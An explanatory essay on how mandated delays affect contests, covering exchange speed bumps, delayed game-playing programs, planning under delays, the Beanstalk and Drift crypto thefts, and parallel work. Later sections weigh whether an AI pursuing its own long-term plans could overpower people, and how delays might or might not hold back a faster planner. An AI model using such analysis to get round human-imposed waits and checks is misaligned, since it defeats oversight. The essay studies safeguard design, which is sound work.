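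From February 2016, Aquis, a European share-trading platform, banned firms trading on their own account from accepting posted prices. The ban, which Aramian and Comerton-Forde liken to an infinite delay, protected market makers from losses to fast traders. Qu found that spreads on Aquis narrowed by 11%, that the quantity on offer at the best price in Europe doubled, and that other exchanges suffered no harm. Aquis later lifted the ban, saying that without the fast firms' orders it had less trading and customers waited longer to trade.

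These cases are limited as evidence because exchanges choose whether to adopt delays. An exchange with few fast traders loses little by slowing them down, and Eurex had fewer than Euronext. The results might be worse on an exchange that depends on fast traders. A delay on one exchange also doesn't show what would happen if every exchange had one and fast traders had nowhere else to go.

### Slowing a whole market

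Rain briefly creates something like that situation. A few firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is faster than fiber-optic cable, and heavy rain disrupts the signal. Shkilko and Sokolov found that spreads narrow when this happens. Rain works like a one-sided delay on the fastest firms, and they can't escape it by sending their orders to a different exchange. But it passes quickly, so these results don't show how firms would adapt to a permanent rule.

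All of these delays are far too short to give a person time to react. By contrast, the betting exchange Betfair, where customers bet against each other, holds bets placed during a live event for several seconds but lets customers cancel their standing offers immediately. This slows bettors such as spectators at the ground, who see a goal before anyone watching on television.

Suppose the broadcast runs four seconds behind, the exchange delays new bets by five seconds, and everyone takes one second to react. The spectator's bet takes effect six seconds after the goal, but the viewer cancels her offer after five, before the spectator can take it. If she is watching a stream that runs eight seconds behind, she cancels after nine seconds, so the spectator's bet goes through first.

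Taiwan's stock exchange slowed trading across an entire national market by grouping orders into periodic auctions. It ran an auction every 25 seconds in 2010 and had shortened the interval to five seconds by 2014. Even five seconds is long enough to remove most of the advantage of reacting quickly. According to Aldridge, Twu and Wang found that the shorter interval improved the market's overall quality but had mixed effects on how well prices reflected information.

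Lee and colleagues studied the switch from batches to continuous trading in 2020. Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, while the accuracy of prices for large companies barely improved. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more than they had under batching, which had protected the slowest traders.

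## How much does a delay hurt a player that can predict?

An investor whose order waits at an exchange risks the price moving before the order takes effect. Any delayed action carries a similar risk, because the situation may change in the meantime. To act well under a delay, a player has to predict what the situation will be when its action takes effect and choose the action for that.

People compensate for a delay in their own vision without noticing. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, cites an estimate that information about motion takes about 100 milliseconds to get from the eye's receptors to the higher visual areas of the brain. A fielder who didn't correct for this delay would reach for where the ball was a tenth of a second earlier. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, point to experiments suggesting that the brain does correct for it, so that people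 perceive a moving object at its predicted current position.

How much a delay hurts a player therefore depends on how well the player can forecast over the length of the wait. If nothing changes during the wait, the delay is harmless. Liotet recalls that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took more than 30 seconds over its first move against the champion Lee Sedol. It lost nothing by this, because a Go board stays the same while a player thinks and AlphaGo had plenty of time left on its clock. A delay is also harmless, or nearly so, if the player can calculate exactly how the world will change.

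### Choosing an action for a later moment

Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. At each time step of a delayed decision process, the player sees the state of the world, meaning everything relevant about the situation, and sends an action that takes effect a fixed number of steps later. Actions that have not yet taken effect wait in a queue.

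Suppose a car responds to the driver's commands four steps late. At step 100 she sees where the car is and how fast it is moving. She also remembers the four commands she sent at steps 96 to 99, none of which has taken effect yet. She chooses her next command like this:

1. She starts from the last state she has seen, the one at step 100.
2. She takes the oldest command in the queue, from step 96, and works out where it will put the car at step 101.
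3. She does the same with the commands from steps 97, 98 and 99, which gives her a forecast for step 104.
4. She picks the best command for that forecast and adds it to the back of the queue. It takes effect at step 104.

At step 101 she sees where the car really is and restarts her forecast from there, so she never has to predict more than four steps ahead.

If what the driver sees is complete, the last state she saw and the queue contain everything she needs. Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*, use this fact to treat a delayed problem as an ordinary one by adding the queue to the description of the state. The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the delay. Firoiu and colleagues trained a program to play a video game with 54 actions to choose from. With a delay of six steps, there were 54⁶, or about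 25 billion, possible queues for every state of the game. No program can learn a separate response to each of them, but simulating forward reduces the queue to one forecast.

If the player's model is exact and the game has no randomness, its forecast is exact too. The delay still holds up the player's first action, so it can lose a race. After that, the player makes the same choices it would have made without the delay, and each takes effect at the right moment.

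### What a little randomness costs

Karamzade and colleagues give a small example of a game involving chance in which one can calculate exactly how much a delay hurts a player. The player is always in one of two positions, A or B. Each position has one safe action, which is unsafe in the other position. An unsafe action ends the game. The safe action earns a point in A and nothing in B. After a safe action, the player is in B at the next step with probability *p*, which is at most one half, and otherwise in A.

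A player with no delay sees where it is, always takes the safe action and plays forever. Now suppose its information arrives one step late. (Karamzade and colleagues delay what the player sees rather than its actions, but either way its actions are based on an out-of-date situation.) The player knows that it started in A, but after that it must act before it finds out where it is. Its best policy is to take A's safe action every time, since A is at least as likely as B. At each step it has a chance *p* of being in B, where that action ends the game.

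To compare the two players we need a value for points that arrive later. Say that a point one step from now is worth *γ* times as much as a point now, where *γ* is the discount. The delayed player is sure of its first point, and each point after that is worth *γ*(1 − *p*) times the one before, because the player also has to survive another step. Adding up the series gives 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). The undelayed player is sure of its first point too and then earns one with probability 1 − *p* at every later step, which comes to (1 − *γp*) / (1 − *γ*). Dividing the delayed player's value by the undelayed player's gives

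(1 − *γ*) / ((1 − *γp*)(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))).

| Randomness *p* | Value without delay (*γ* = 0.9) | Value with delay (*γ* = 0.9) | Share kept (*γ* = 0.9) | Share kept (*γ* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.91 | 9.17 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.26 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Without randomness, the delay does not hurt the player. If the player ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, a one-step delay reduces its value by 42%. A player that gives more weight to the distant future loses more, as the last column shows, because a fatal mistake destroys more of what it values. As *γ* approaches 1, the share of its value that the delayed player keeps falls towards zero for any *p* above zero.

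The example is deliberately harsh, since one wrong action ends everything. Karamzade and colleagues use it to show that there is no general limit on how much a short delay can hurt a player. They also note that Liotet and colleagues found such a limit for smoother worlds, where a small change in the situation has only small consequences.

The example is also unusual because all the damage comes from the first step of delay. With a delay of ten steps, the player would still take A's action every time and survive just as often, because its position is redrawn at random at each step. Liotet proves the general rule that the best return a player can attain falls as the delay gets longer, but the rate of decline varies, and here the decline stops after one step. Forecasts usually lose accuracy more gradually. If a situation has a 1% chance of changing unpredictably at each step, a forecast that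 it will stay the same is right about 90% of the time over ten steps and 37% over a hundred.

Karamzade and colleagues also used four methods to train programs to control simulated robots under delays, and the loss differed greatly from task to task. On balancing a pole on a cart, the methods scored between 987 and 993 with a delay of two steps and between 917 and 980 with a delay of ten. On making a two-legged figure walk, the same increase in delay lowered the scores from between 733 and 916 to between 231 and 519. A cart with a pole is easy to simulate, but a walking body is much harder because its feet keep hitting the ground.

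The gap between the methods grew with the delay. One method simulated forward a step at a time, as the driver does, and its small errors accumulated. On a running task with a delay of 20 steps it scored 204, while a program that learned its response directly from the last state and the queue scored 418. A program that had trained with no delay, and used forecasts only when the delay appeared in testing, scored 120. With a delay of two steps, the three scores were close, at 669, 633 and 596. A long delay therefore hurts most when it is new to the player, and training under it recovers some of the loss. Anyone who measures the effect of a mandated delay soon after imposing it will probably overestimate the lasting effect.

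### Losing to a professional by less

The best early tests against people used *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a 2001 fighting game in which two characters try to knock each other off a platform. It runs at 60 frames a second, and good players play at the limits of their reaction time.

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a program trained to play the game with a reaction time of two frames, or 33 milliseconds. It played ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th in the world and outscored each of them, with 65 knockouts to their 36. The main criticism was that no human could react so fast, so the researchers tried adding delays. The program stayed fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but its performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 170 milliseconds. Even those delays are shorter than a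 person's reaction time.

They suspected that the handicap itself was only part of the reason. A delay puts more time between an action and its reward, which makes it harder for a program to learn which action led to it. Experiments like this one therefore combine the difficulty of playing under a delay with the difficulty of learning under one, and a better learning method can reduce the second.

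The 2018 study first confirmed the problem on six Atari games, where delays of up to a third of a second lowered the scores on five and gave mixed results on the sixth. The study then added a model of the game to its *Melee* program, which used it to simulate forward through the queue. When programs with a delay of four steps trained against each other, the one that forecast all four steps beat those that forecast two or none by a wide margin. Forecasting did not help against the game's built-in opponent, which is mostly deterministic and easy to exploit, and the slower training made the forecasting program slightly worse.

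Finally, they played against Professor Pro, then the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. Each step lasted two frames, so a six-step delay lasted 200 milliseconds.

| Delay | Steps forecast | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (233 ms) | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The programs that forecast won 5 of 15 games, and the one that didn't won none of 6. This is weak evidence by itself, because a program with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would lose six in a row about 9% of the time. Together with the matches between programs, though, it is good evidence that forecasting made up for much of the disadvantage the delay caused.

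Forecasting also took time. With a delay of nine steps, the 2018 program couldn't simulate quickly enough to keep up with the game. Its model could predict where a character in mid-air would land, but it treated the opponent as part of the environment and had no way to represent the opponent's choices.

### An empty track

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a Sony program that learned to drive in the realistic racing game *Gran Turismo*. GT Sophy normally needed 23 to 30 milliseconds to respond. To see how much that mattered, the researchers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and had it drive laps alone at Lago Maggiore, the track where the best humans came closest to it. With all three delays, it lapped faster than any person had.

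At 200 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 14 meters during a 250-millisecond delay. But GT Sophy's input included the shape of the track for roughly the next six seconds of driving, far longer than the delay. Nothing else moved on the track, and its own car followed the game's physics, which it had practiced with for the equivalent of tens of thousands of hours. A small error can be disastrous at the limit of the tires' grip, but its predictions were evidently good enough to cope with the delay.

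Other cars made forecasting harder even without an added delay. A human driver may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. Versions that had raced only against copies of themselves ran into the car in front when this happened, so the researchers had to train GT Sophy against a mixture of opponents. In July 2021 a team of four GT Sophys lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70, and in October an improved version won the rematch by 104 to 52. GT Sophy had no added delay in either event. The tests with a delay show that it could drive very well a quarter of a second late, but not whether it could have raced people that way.

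Ace, the table tennis robot, shows where forecasts tend to go wrong. It has no added delay, but fast play leaves so little time that Sony AI trained it to anticipate the ball's flight. This works well most of the time because the flight obeys physics. But when Ace met stronger opponents, its engineers found that their model overestimated air drag on very hard smashes and predicted that the ball would drop sooner than it did. A forecast can be excellent over the range of play that produced it and poor just outside that range, and a good opponent will look for shots it gets wrong.

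### A live opponent

Delayed programs have also done well against people in a game where both sides choose their moves simultaneously. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained programs for duels in *Blade & Soul*, an online role-playing game. They delayed each program's decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the reaction time of the game's professionals, and matched the programs against five professionals, playing some of them at the 2018 world championship.

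Oh and colleagues trained three versions of the program with different styles, which together won 21 of 34 games. The aggressive one won 11 and lost 1, the balanced one won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive one won 5 and lost 5. According to the professionals, the aggressive version did better partly because people need short breaks between exchanges and it never allowed them any. A program doesn't need those breaks, even when it plays with a delay. Attacking also makes the opponent do more of the reacting, so an attacker's own delay probably hurts it less. No version played without the delay, so the results don't measure how much the delay hurt them.

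AlphaStar's matches don't isolate the effect of a delay either, because DeepMind limited both its reaction speed and its rate of action. A delay alone doesn't lower the rate. Firoiu and colleagues (2018) note that top *StarCraft* professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute, while a program that acts on every second frame takes 1,800. With a 200-millisecond delay, the program would have six actions in the queue at any time but would still take 1,800 a minute.

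More recent programs play with much longer delays. As vladfi1 explains in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, the successor to the 2017 *Melee* program began by imitating recorded human games, which made it play more like a person. The Slippi-AI versions now in circulation are strong players even though their actions take effect after a delay of 18, 21 or 24 frames (300 to 400 milliseconds), which is longer than the 231 milliseconds people average on a simple button press.

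A delayed program has beaten a strong opponent that had no added delay. The larger of the two *Melee* programs in *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) plays without added delay and won 234 of 238 games against specialists from the 2017 project, which also play without a delay. But it lost 10 of 12 games to a Slippi-AI program that specializes in one character and acts 350 milliseconds late, a delay longer than a person's reaction latency. Results between programs don't always carry over from one pairing to the next, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that reaction latency decides such games.

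The small program, which had more training, beat the same specialist in all 12 games. Overall it won 240 of 244 games against Slippi-AI programs with delays of 21 or 24 frames. It also won all 68 games against a Slippi-AI program with no delay, so faster reactions alone don't explain its record. The large program won 85% of its games against the undelayed program but only 61% against the delayed ones. If the delay had been what held the Slippi-AI programs back, the undelayed one should have been the hardest to beat. It may have been a weaker player for other reasons, and Janati and colleagues say they haven't isolated the effect of the delay. Their results do show that differences in skill between these programs can outweigh a 350-millisecond delay.

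### From reacting to predicting

The clearest account of how a delay affects a contest comes from *Footsies*, a much simpler fighting game in which two characters step back and forth and try to land a hit. A single special attack wins the round. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) turns the game into a test environment for learning programs in which researchers can set the delay.

The game's four attacks can hit 2, 3, 4 and 11 frames after they visibly start. A player with no delay can see the slowest one start and block it in plenty of time. With a delay of 12 frames (200 milliseconds), even that attack lands before a block can take effect, so the player has to predict it. The player can still punish an opponent who misses, because the attacks leave the attacker exposed for 15 to 47 frames afterwards.

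McDonald and colleagues found that with no delay, the programs settled into purely reactive play. As the delay got longer, play came to depend on predicting what the opponent intended, and at very long delays it looked nearly random. They then compared programs trained with delays of 0 and 12 frames. Against an opponent that pressed buttons at random, the undelayed program won more often than the delayed one. But against an opponent that just stood still, the undelayed program did very badly, while the delayed one won nearly every time. The undelayed program had learned to respond to its opponent's moves, so it had nothing to respond to when the opponent stood still, whereas the delayed program had learned to attack.

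In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can see the opponent's hand before choosing wins every round. If a delay forces both to choose blind, and the opponent picks each hand at random with equal probability, no forecast helps and the two break even in the long run. If the opponent instead picks rock half the time and the others a quarter each, a player who has noticed this can always choose paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. This advantage comes from knowing the opponent's habits, and the opponent can remove it by being less predictable.

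A delay thus turns a contest of reaction into one of prediction, which need not favor the slower side. Suppose the two contestants who react in 10 and 250 milliseconds each have to forecast what the other will be doing when their own action lands. With a uniform delay of one second, the faster side forecasts 1.01 seconds ahead and the slower side 1.25. Suppose also that the slower side's chance of being right starts at 100% and halves with every second it has to look ahead. The faster side may forecast equally well, or it may have a better model, whose chance of being right halves only every two seconds.

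| Uniform delay | Slower side right | Faster side right, equal model | Faster side right, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1 second | 42% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 seconds | 2.6% | 3.1% | 18% |

If both sides forecast equally well, the delay shrinks the faster side's lead from 15 percentage points to 8 and then to half a point. If the faster side has the better model, a one-second delay widens its lead from 16 points to 28. With a five-second delay, the lead is still 15 points, and the faster side is right about seven times as often as its opponent.

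## What does a delay do to a plan made in advance?

The faster side needs a good forecast only when its best action depends on recent events. A fund that has decided to sell its shares at noon, whatever the price, can deal with a ten-second delay by sending the order ten seconds early, so the sale still happens at noon.

### Acting early

Suppose a delay lasts *d* seconds. An action that doesn't depend on information from the last *d* seconds before it takes effect can be submitted *d* seconds early, so it loses nothing. An action that does depend on that information loses whatever the information was worth. For example, if news in the last ten seconds would have changed a fund's decision on one day in a hundred, and each change would have saved $50,000, a ten-second delay costs the fund $500 a day on average.

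Reaction latency hardly matters for actions planned in advance. A contestant who takes 250 milliseconds to react can send an order ten seconds early as easily as one who takes 10 milliseconds. Timing is harder under a random delay because nobody knows how early to send the order. If waits run from zero to ten seconds, an order sent five seconds before noon can land anywhere from five seconds before noon to five seconds after.

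Many plans also include responses to things that haven't happened yet. In game theory, a strategy specifies a player's response to every situation that could come up. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, describe it as a rule for choosing a move based on all the moves before it.

A player with a complete strategy has already decided what to do in every situation, but she still has to see which one comes up. If a trader has prepared one order for good news and another for bad, a ten-second delay means the order she chooses will arrive at least ten seconds after the news. Preparation shortens her reaction latency but not the delay.

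A trader can avoid the delay if the exchange accepts the plan itself. An instruction such as "sell if the price falls below $10" can go through the delay beforehand, and the exchange then carries it out as soon as the condition holds. Pegged orders on IEX work in much the same way.

A trader can also avoid the delay if the rules let her withdraw an order while it waits. Suppose the delay is one second and an announcement is due at noon. A fast trader who can read the news and cancel within 10 milliseconds sends a buy order 990 milliseconds before noon. If the news is bad, she cancels the order. If the news is good, the order takes effect 10 milliseconds after noon, just as it would have with no delay. A slower trader who needs 250 milliseconds to cancel has to time his order to take effect 240 milliseconds later, so the fast trader keeps her whole lead. A rule that exempts cancellations from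 the delay should therefore exempt only the cancellation of standing offers, and should not let traders cancel orders that are still waiting.

### Orders sent in pieces

Some futures traders found a way to back out of an order without cancelling it. A message can cross a network in several fragments, and an exchange can't act on an order until it has all of them. Mavroudis and Melton describe traders who sent an exchange all but the last fragment of an order shortly before an economic announcement with two possible outcomes. They sent the last fragment if the outcome was favorable, and if it wasn't, they deliberately corrupted the fragment to spoil the order.

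These traders avoided the time it takes to transmit a message, a delay that no rule had imposed. The method would also work against a mandated delay if the clock started when the first fragment arrived. A designer can prevent that by starting the clock only when an action is complete.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange patented a way to detect traders who start sending an order early. The patent, *Message processing protocol which mitigates optimistic messaging behavior* (Lariviere, Hosman and colleagues, 2022), divides an order into data that depend on an event and data that don't. If all the data that don't depend on the event arrive before any that do, the system treats the sender as having started early and disconnects it. CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* describes a milder measure, in which an order split across packets gets at least three microseconds of extra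 processing, during which a rival's complete order can overtake it.

Traders at Eurex do something similar over billionths of a second. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), a presentation by the exchange's owner, calls it speculative triggering, which means starting to send an order before all the necessary information is available. The price and quantity in a market update arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after its first bit. The fastest firms start transmitting an order as soon as an update begins and read the rest while they transmit. If they then decide against the trade, they redirect the order to an address where the network discards it.

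That still requires an update to have begun. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleges that some rivals went further and continuously streamed the opening of an order, so that one was always under way when an update came. According to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this gains up to 6.4 nanoseconds and makes a firm four times as likely to be first. Eurex maintained that the technique complied with its rules, and announced that its limit of 30,000 messages a second on each connection would cover these partial messages from April 20, 2026.

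Streaming works even when nobody knows when the news will come, but it takes an enormous number of messages, so a rate limit restricts it much more than a delay would.

### The Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk was a blockchain project that issued a currency meant to hold a stable value. Its users voted on changes to its software, and people with more money in the project had more votes. An emergency rule let a proposal take effect if it had waited 24 hours and had about two-thirds of the votes. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, describe how an attacker used this rule in April 2022:

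1. The attacker filed a proposal that referred to a program at an address worked out in advance. The program wasn't there yet, so nobody could read it.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. On April 17 the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. Such a loan needs no security, because the blockchain undoes the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it.
4. With the borrowed money the attacker gained about 80% of the votes, installed the program, passed the proposal, moved the project's funds out and repaid the loan.

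The last two steps took more than 20 operations, all in a single transaction. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organizations of this kind, puts the total damage at about $182 million.

The 24-hour wait delayed the attacker by only a day. The attacker didn't need any information from that day to file the proposal, and so could file it a day early. The later operations depended on one another, but the attacker had planned the whole sequence in advance and bundled it, so no delay fell between them. The proposal was public throughout the wait, but nobody stopped it.

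A much shorter wait between acquiring votes and casting them would have defeated the attack. A flash loan lasts for only one transaction, so even a few seconds would have made it unusable. Wango and colleagues note that Compound, another blockchain project, introduced a two-day wait before newly acquired votes count. Someone with a billion dollars of their own could sit out that wait too, but few people have that much money to leave in place for two days.

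Maker, a lending project, had closed a similar gap two years earlier. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) analyzed how an attacker could take over Maker's voting system and found that flash loans increased the risk. In February 2020, after a warning from the researchers, Maker activated a 24-hour delay between a vote and its result taking effect. An attacker who won a vote with borrowed money would still have to wait a day to reach the funds.

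### Petrol prices in Perth

Companies can also plan jointly under a delay without discussing it. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch program has required petrol stations to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm. The prices take effect at 6 am and stay fixed for 24 hours. This is a form of batching with a one-day interval, and it removes any advantage from reacting quickly. By the end of its 24 hours, a price is based on information that is 40 hours old.

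Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied the prices of every petrol station in Perth from 2001 to 2015. Prices rose sharply, then fell a little each day until the next rise. Before 2009 the rises came on various days of the week. Then BP, the largest retailer, began raising its prices on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. Leading was expensive for BP, which kept to Wednesdays when Caltex moved its rises to Fridays that August and the others did the same. For four months, BP's prices were 10 to 15% above its rivals' for two days a week.

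In some weeks BP also skipped Wednesday and raised its prices on Thursday instead, apparently to test whether the others would raise theirs without a lead to follow. In one such week in 2010 the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths didn't, but in later ones they did. From August 2012 BP stopped leading, and the main companies all raised their prices on Thursdays even though none could see the others' prices before submitting its own. They had also settled on cutting prices by two cents a litre on the days in between.

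A plan to raise the price on Thursday and cut it by two cents on every other day needs no information from the day before, so a one-day delay doesn't interfere with it. The average margin in Perth rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after. Margins were growing across Australia, though, and Byrne and de Roos estimate that between 1.00 and 3.49 cents of the increase was specific to Perth, depending on the period and method.

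The study doesn't show that the delay caused the coordination, which appeared only after FuelWatch had been running for eight years. FuelWatch also publishes every station's prices, including the next day's from 2:30 pm, so the companies could monitor one another perfectly. This monitoring probably helped them coordinate more than the delay did. By itself, the delay should have made coordination harder, because a station that undercut its rivals could keep the extra customers for a full day before anyone responded. The companies still coordinated, but it took them more than three years, or about 1,200 daily rounds.

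### More time to think

While a party waits for the result of one action, it can think about the next. A delay therefore gives both sides time to think, and the side that thinks faster can get more done in that time. If one side thinks 50 times as fast as the other, it can do as much thinking in a one-day delay as the other could in 50 days.

Suppose the best next move takes the slower side ten days to work out. The faster side needs 4.8 hours. Who finds the move depends on how long the rules make them wait between moves:

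| Wait between moves | Slower side finds the move | Faster side finds the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | No | No |
| 1 day | No | Yes |
| 10 days | Yes | Yes |

A delay levels a contest of planning only if it is long enough for the slower side to finish its thinking. A shorter delay can leave the slower side worse off than no delay at all. If the slower side needs more than a day, lengthening the wait from an hour to a day helps only the faster side. A one-day wait might be more than enough for choosing between two known options and far too short for finding a flaw in a long contract.

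### When things change during the wait

A delay makes every plan rest on older information, so a plan can fail if something it depends on changes before it takes effect. Such a change temporarily set back the attackers who stole about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, in April 2026. Drift said publicly that the theft appeared to have involved "multi-week preparation and staged execution" (The Hacker News, 2026).

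Drift, an exchange on Solana, had a council of five, and any two members could approve a change to the way it ran. An approval on Solana normally expires soon after the member signs it. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, and they probably tricked members into signing. They apparently had the signatures they needed by March 23. On March 27 Drift made a planned change to the council's membership, which voided those signatures. By March 30 the attackers had apparently collected two new ones. On April 1 they used them to take control and emptied the exchange in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

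Drift imposed no delay on approved changes, so the attackers' signatures didn't have to stay valid through a waiting period. Suppose that once a week, at a moment the attacker can't predict, a defender changes something the attack depends on. The change will almost never interrupt an action that takes effect immediately. It will fall within a one-day delay one time in seven, and within a delay of a week or more every time. The attacker can start again, as the Drift attackers did, but takes the same risk each time.

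Expiry dates limit planning more directly than delays do, because they set how early anyone can collect an approval. If the signatures had expired within minutes, the attackers would have had to deceive two council members at nearly the same time.

### How far ahead is it worth planning?

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior planning gives much advantage over long periods, even when nobody is trying to disrupt the plan. They think an AI pursuing its own long-term strategy probably wouldn't overpower people who use AI systems for shorter tasks, because extra thinking power has diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead.

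Barak and Edelman compare planning with weather forecasting. Over a few days, a complex model that needs a lot of computing beats a simple one by a wide margin. Further out, the weather is so unpredictable that the complex model loses its advantage, and eventually neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same to be true of companies and countries, whose fortunes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If so, a plan with many branching moves and countermoves is worth much less than it would be in chess.

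Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to long-range decisions, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is weak evidence about a contest between very unequal minds, since nobody in the sample could think 50 times as fast as anyone else.

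If they are right, a long enough delay eventually reduces the better planner's advantage by pushing the contest beyond the range of anyone's forecasts. In the earlier example, the slower side's chance of predicting correctly halves with every second it looks ahead, and the faster side's halves every two seconds. Each side looks ahead by the delay plus its own reaction latency, which is 250 milliseconds for the slower side and 10 for the faster. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the faster side is right 59% of the time and the slower side 30%, which is about as large as the lead gets. With a delay of ten seconds, the lead is down to 3 percentage points. To weaken the better planner, a delay therefore has to be longer than the intermediate lengths at which better planning helps most.

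Preparing for every possible future would remove the need to predict which one will happen, but the number of futures multiplies with each step planned ahead. Suppose each round of a negotiation can turn out in ten ways, and the slower side needs half an hour to work out a response to each. In a one-day wait it can prepare 48 responses, while a side that thinks 50 times as fast can prepare 2,400. Full preparation takes 10 responses for the first round, 100 more for the second and 1,000 more for the third. Thinking 50 times as fast therefore lets a side prepare completely for only three rounds instead of one.

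A sensible planner would ignore unlikely outcomes. If two of the ten outcomes in each round have a combined probability of 80%, preparing for just those two takes 2 responses for the first round, 4 for the second, 8 for the third and so on. The slower side can then cover four rounds and the faster side ten. But the chance that events stay within the plan is 41% over four rounds and only 11% over ten.

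After each round, however, both sides can discard the branches that didn't happen and plan again, and the faster side gets another 50 days of thought to do it. It rarely needs to plan ten rounds ahead if it can plan three rounds ahead every time. This makes Barak and Edelman's argument less reassuring in a contest with many rounds. Their argument applies best to an action that its owner has already submitted and can no longer revise.

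One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, whereas the argument has to hold for every plan. The Beanstalk and Drift thefts give this objection some support. Both attackers planned around software, which will do the same thing next week as it does today unless somebody changes it, so most of what they prepared would still work after a delay. The exception at Drift was the attackers' pair of signatures, which stopped working because they depended on who sat on the council.

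## What does a delay do to many actions taken at once?

A party can start new actions while its earlier ones wait. Suppose a trader submits 100 orders a second under a ten-second delay. Ten seconds later she has 1,000 orders waiting, and from then on 100 take effect every second, the same rate as with no delay. Doubling the delay would raise the number waiting to 2,000, but 100 would still take effect every second.

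This is an example of Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of things in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive times the average time each spends there. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop holds five customers on average, whether they arrive evenly or in bursts. For a mandated delay, the law gives

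actions under way = rate of submission × length of the wait.

The law assumes that the queue doesn't grow forever, as it would if a person had to approve each action and couldn't keep up.

A longer delay increases the number of actions waiting at once without changing the rate at which a party can act, unless something limits how many it can have waiting. In that case, a longer delay lowers the rate. For example, if an exchange makes traders set aside $1,000 for each waiting order, a trader with $50,000 can have only 50 orders waiting. She can submit 50 a day with a one-day delay and 50 a second with a one-second delay.

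### Total work and the longest chain

Two measures from parallel computing, in which many processors share a task, give a precise way to work out which tasks a delay slows down. A task's work is its total number of steps, and its span is the number of steps in its longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. If each step takes one second, *p* processors need at least work/*p* seconds, and no number of processors can finish in fewer seconds than the span.

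A simple schedule comes close to both limits by never leaving a processor idle while a step is ready to run. All the processors can be busy at once for at most work/*p* seconds in total. Whenever some are idle, every ready step is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can happen for no longer than the span. The total time is therefore at most work/*p* plus the span.

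Now add a mandated delay. Each action takes *s* seconds to prepare and then waits *D* seconds. The processor that prepared it is free during the wait, so the total time is at most

(work × *s*) / *p* + span × (*s* + *D*).

The completion time is also at least as long as the larger of the two terms. Only the second term includes the delay, so the delay multiplies the longest chain of dependent actions, not the total work.

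Suppose a project has 1,000 actions that each take one second to prepare, and the longest chain in which each action depends on the one before has ten actions. Without a delay, one worker finishes in about 17 minutes. With a one-day delay on each action, the worker needs ten days plus at most 17 minutes. Waiting for each action to take effect before preparing the next would take 1,000 days.

Independent trials have a span of one, meaning that no trial has to wait for another's result. If each result comes back after a day, a company that runs 10,000 trials together has all the results in one day, whereas running them one at a time would take about 27 years.

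Under a uniform delay, the slower side can also submit in bulk, but it falls behind because it prepares actions more slowly. A person who prepares one trial every ten minutes for eight hours a day needs 209 working days to prepare 10,000 trials. A machine that prepares one every 10 milliseconds needs 100 seconds. A one-day delay makes both finish a day later, so the machine keeps its whole lead.

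### Finding one record among a million

Many tasks fall between a single chain of dependent steps and a set of independent trials. Suppose someone wants to find one record in a sorted list of a million. She can pick any position and ask whether her record comes before or after it, but each answer takes a day.

Someone searching a sorted list of a million records with one question a day asks about the middle of the list, then the middle of the half that contains her record, and so on. Each answer halves the list, and since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, she needs 20 days.

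With 999 questions a day, she needs two days to find her record. On the first day she asks about every thousandth record. From the answers she learns which block of 1,000 contains hers, and on the second day she asks about 999 records in that block. If none of them is hers, hers is the one she left out.

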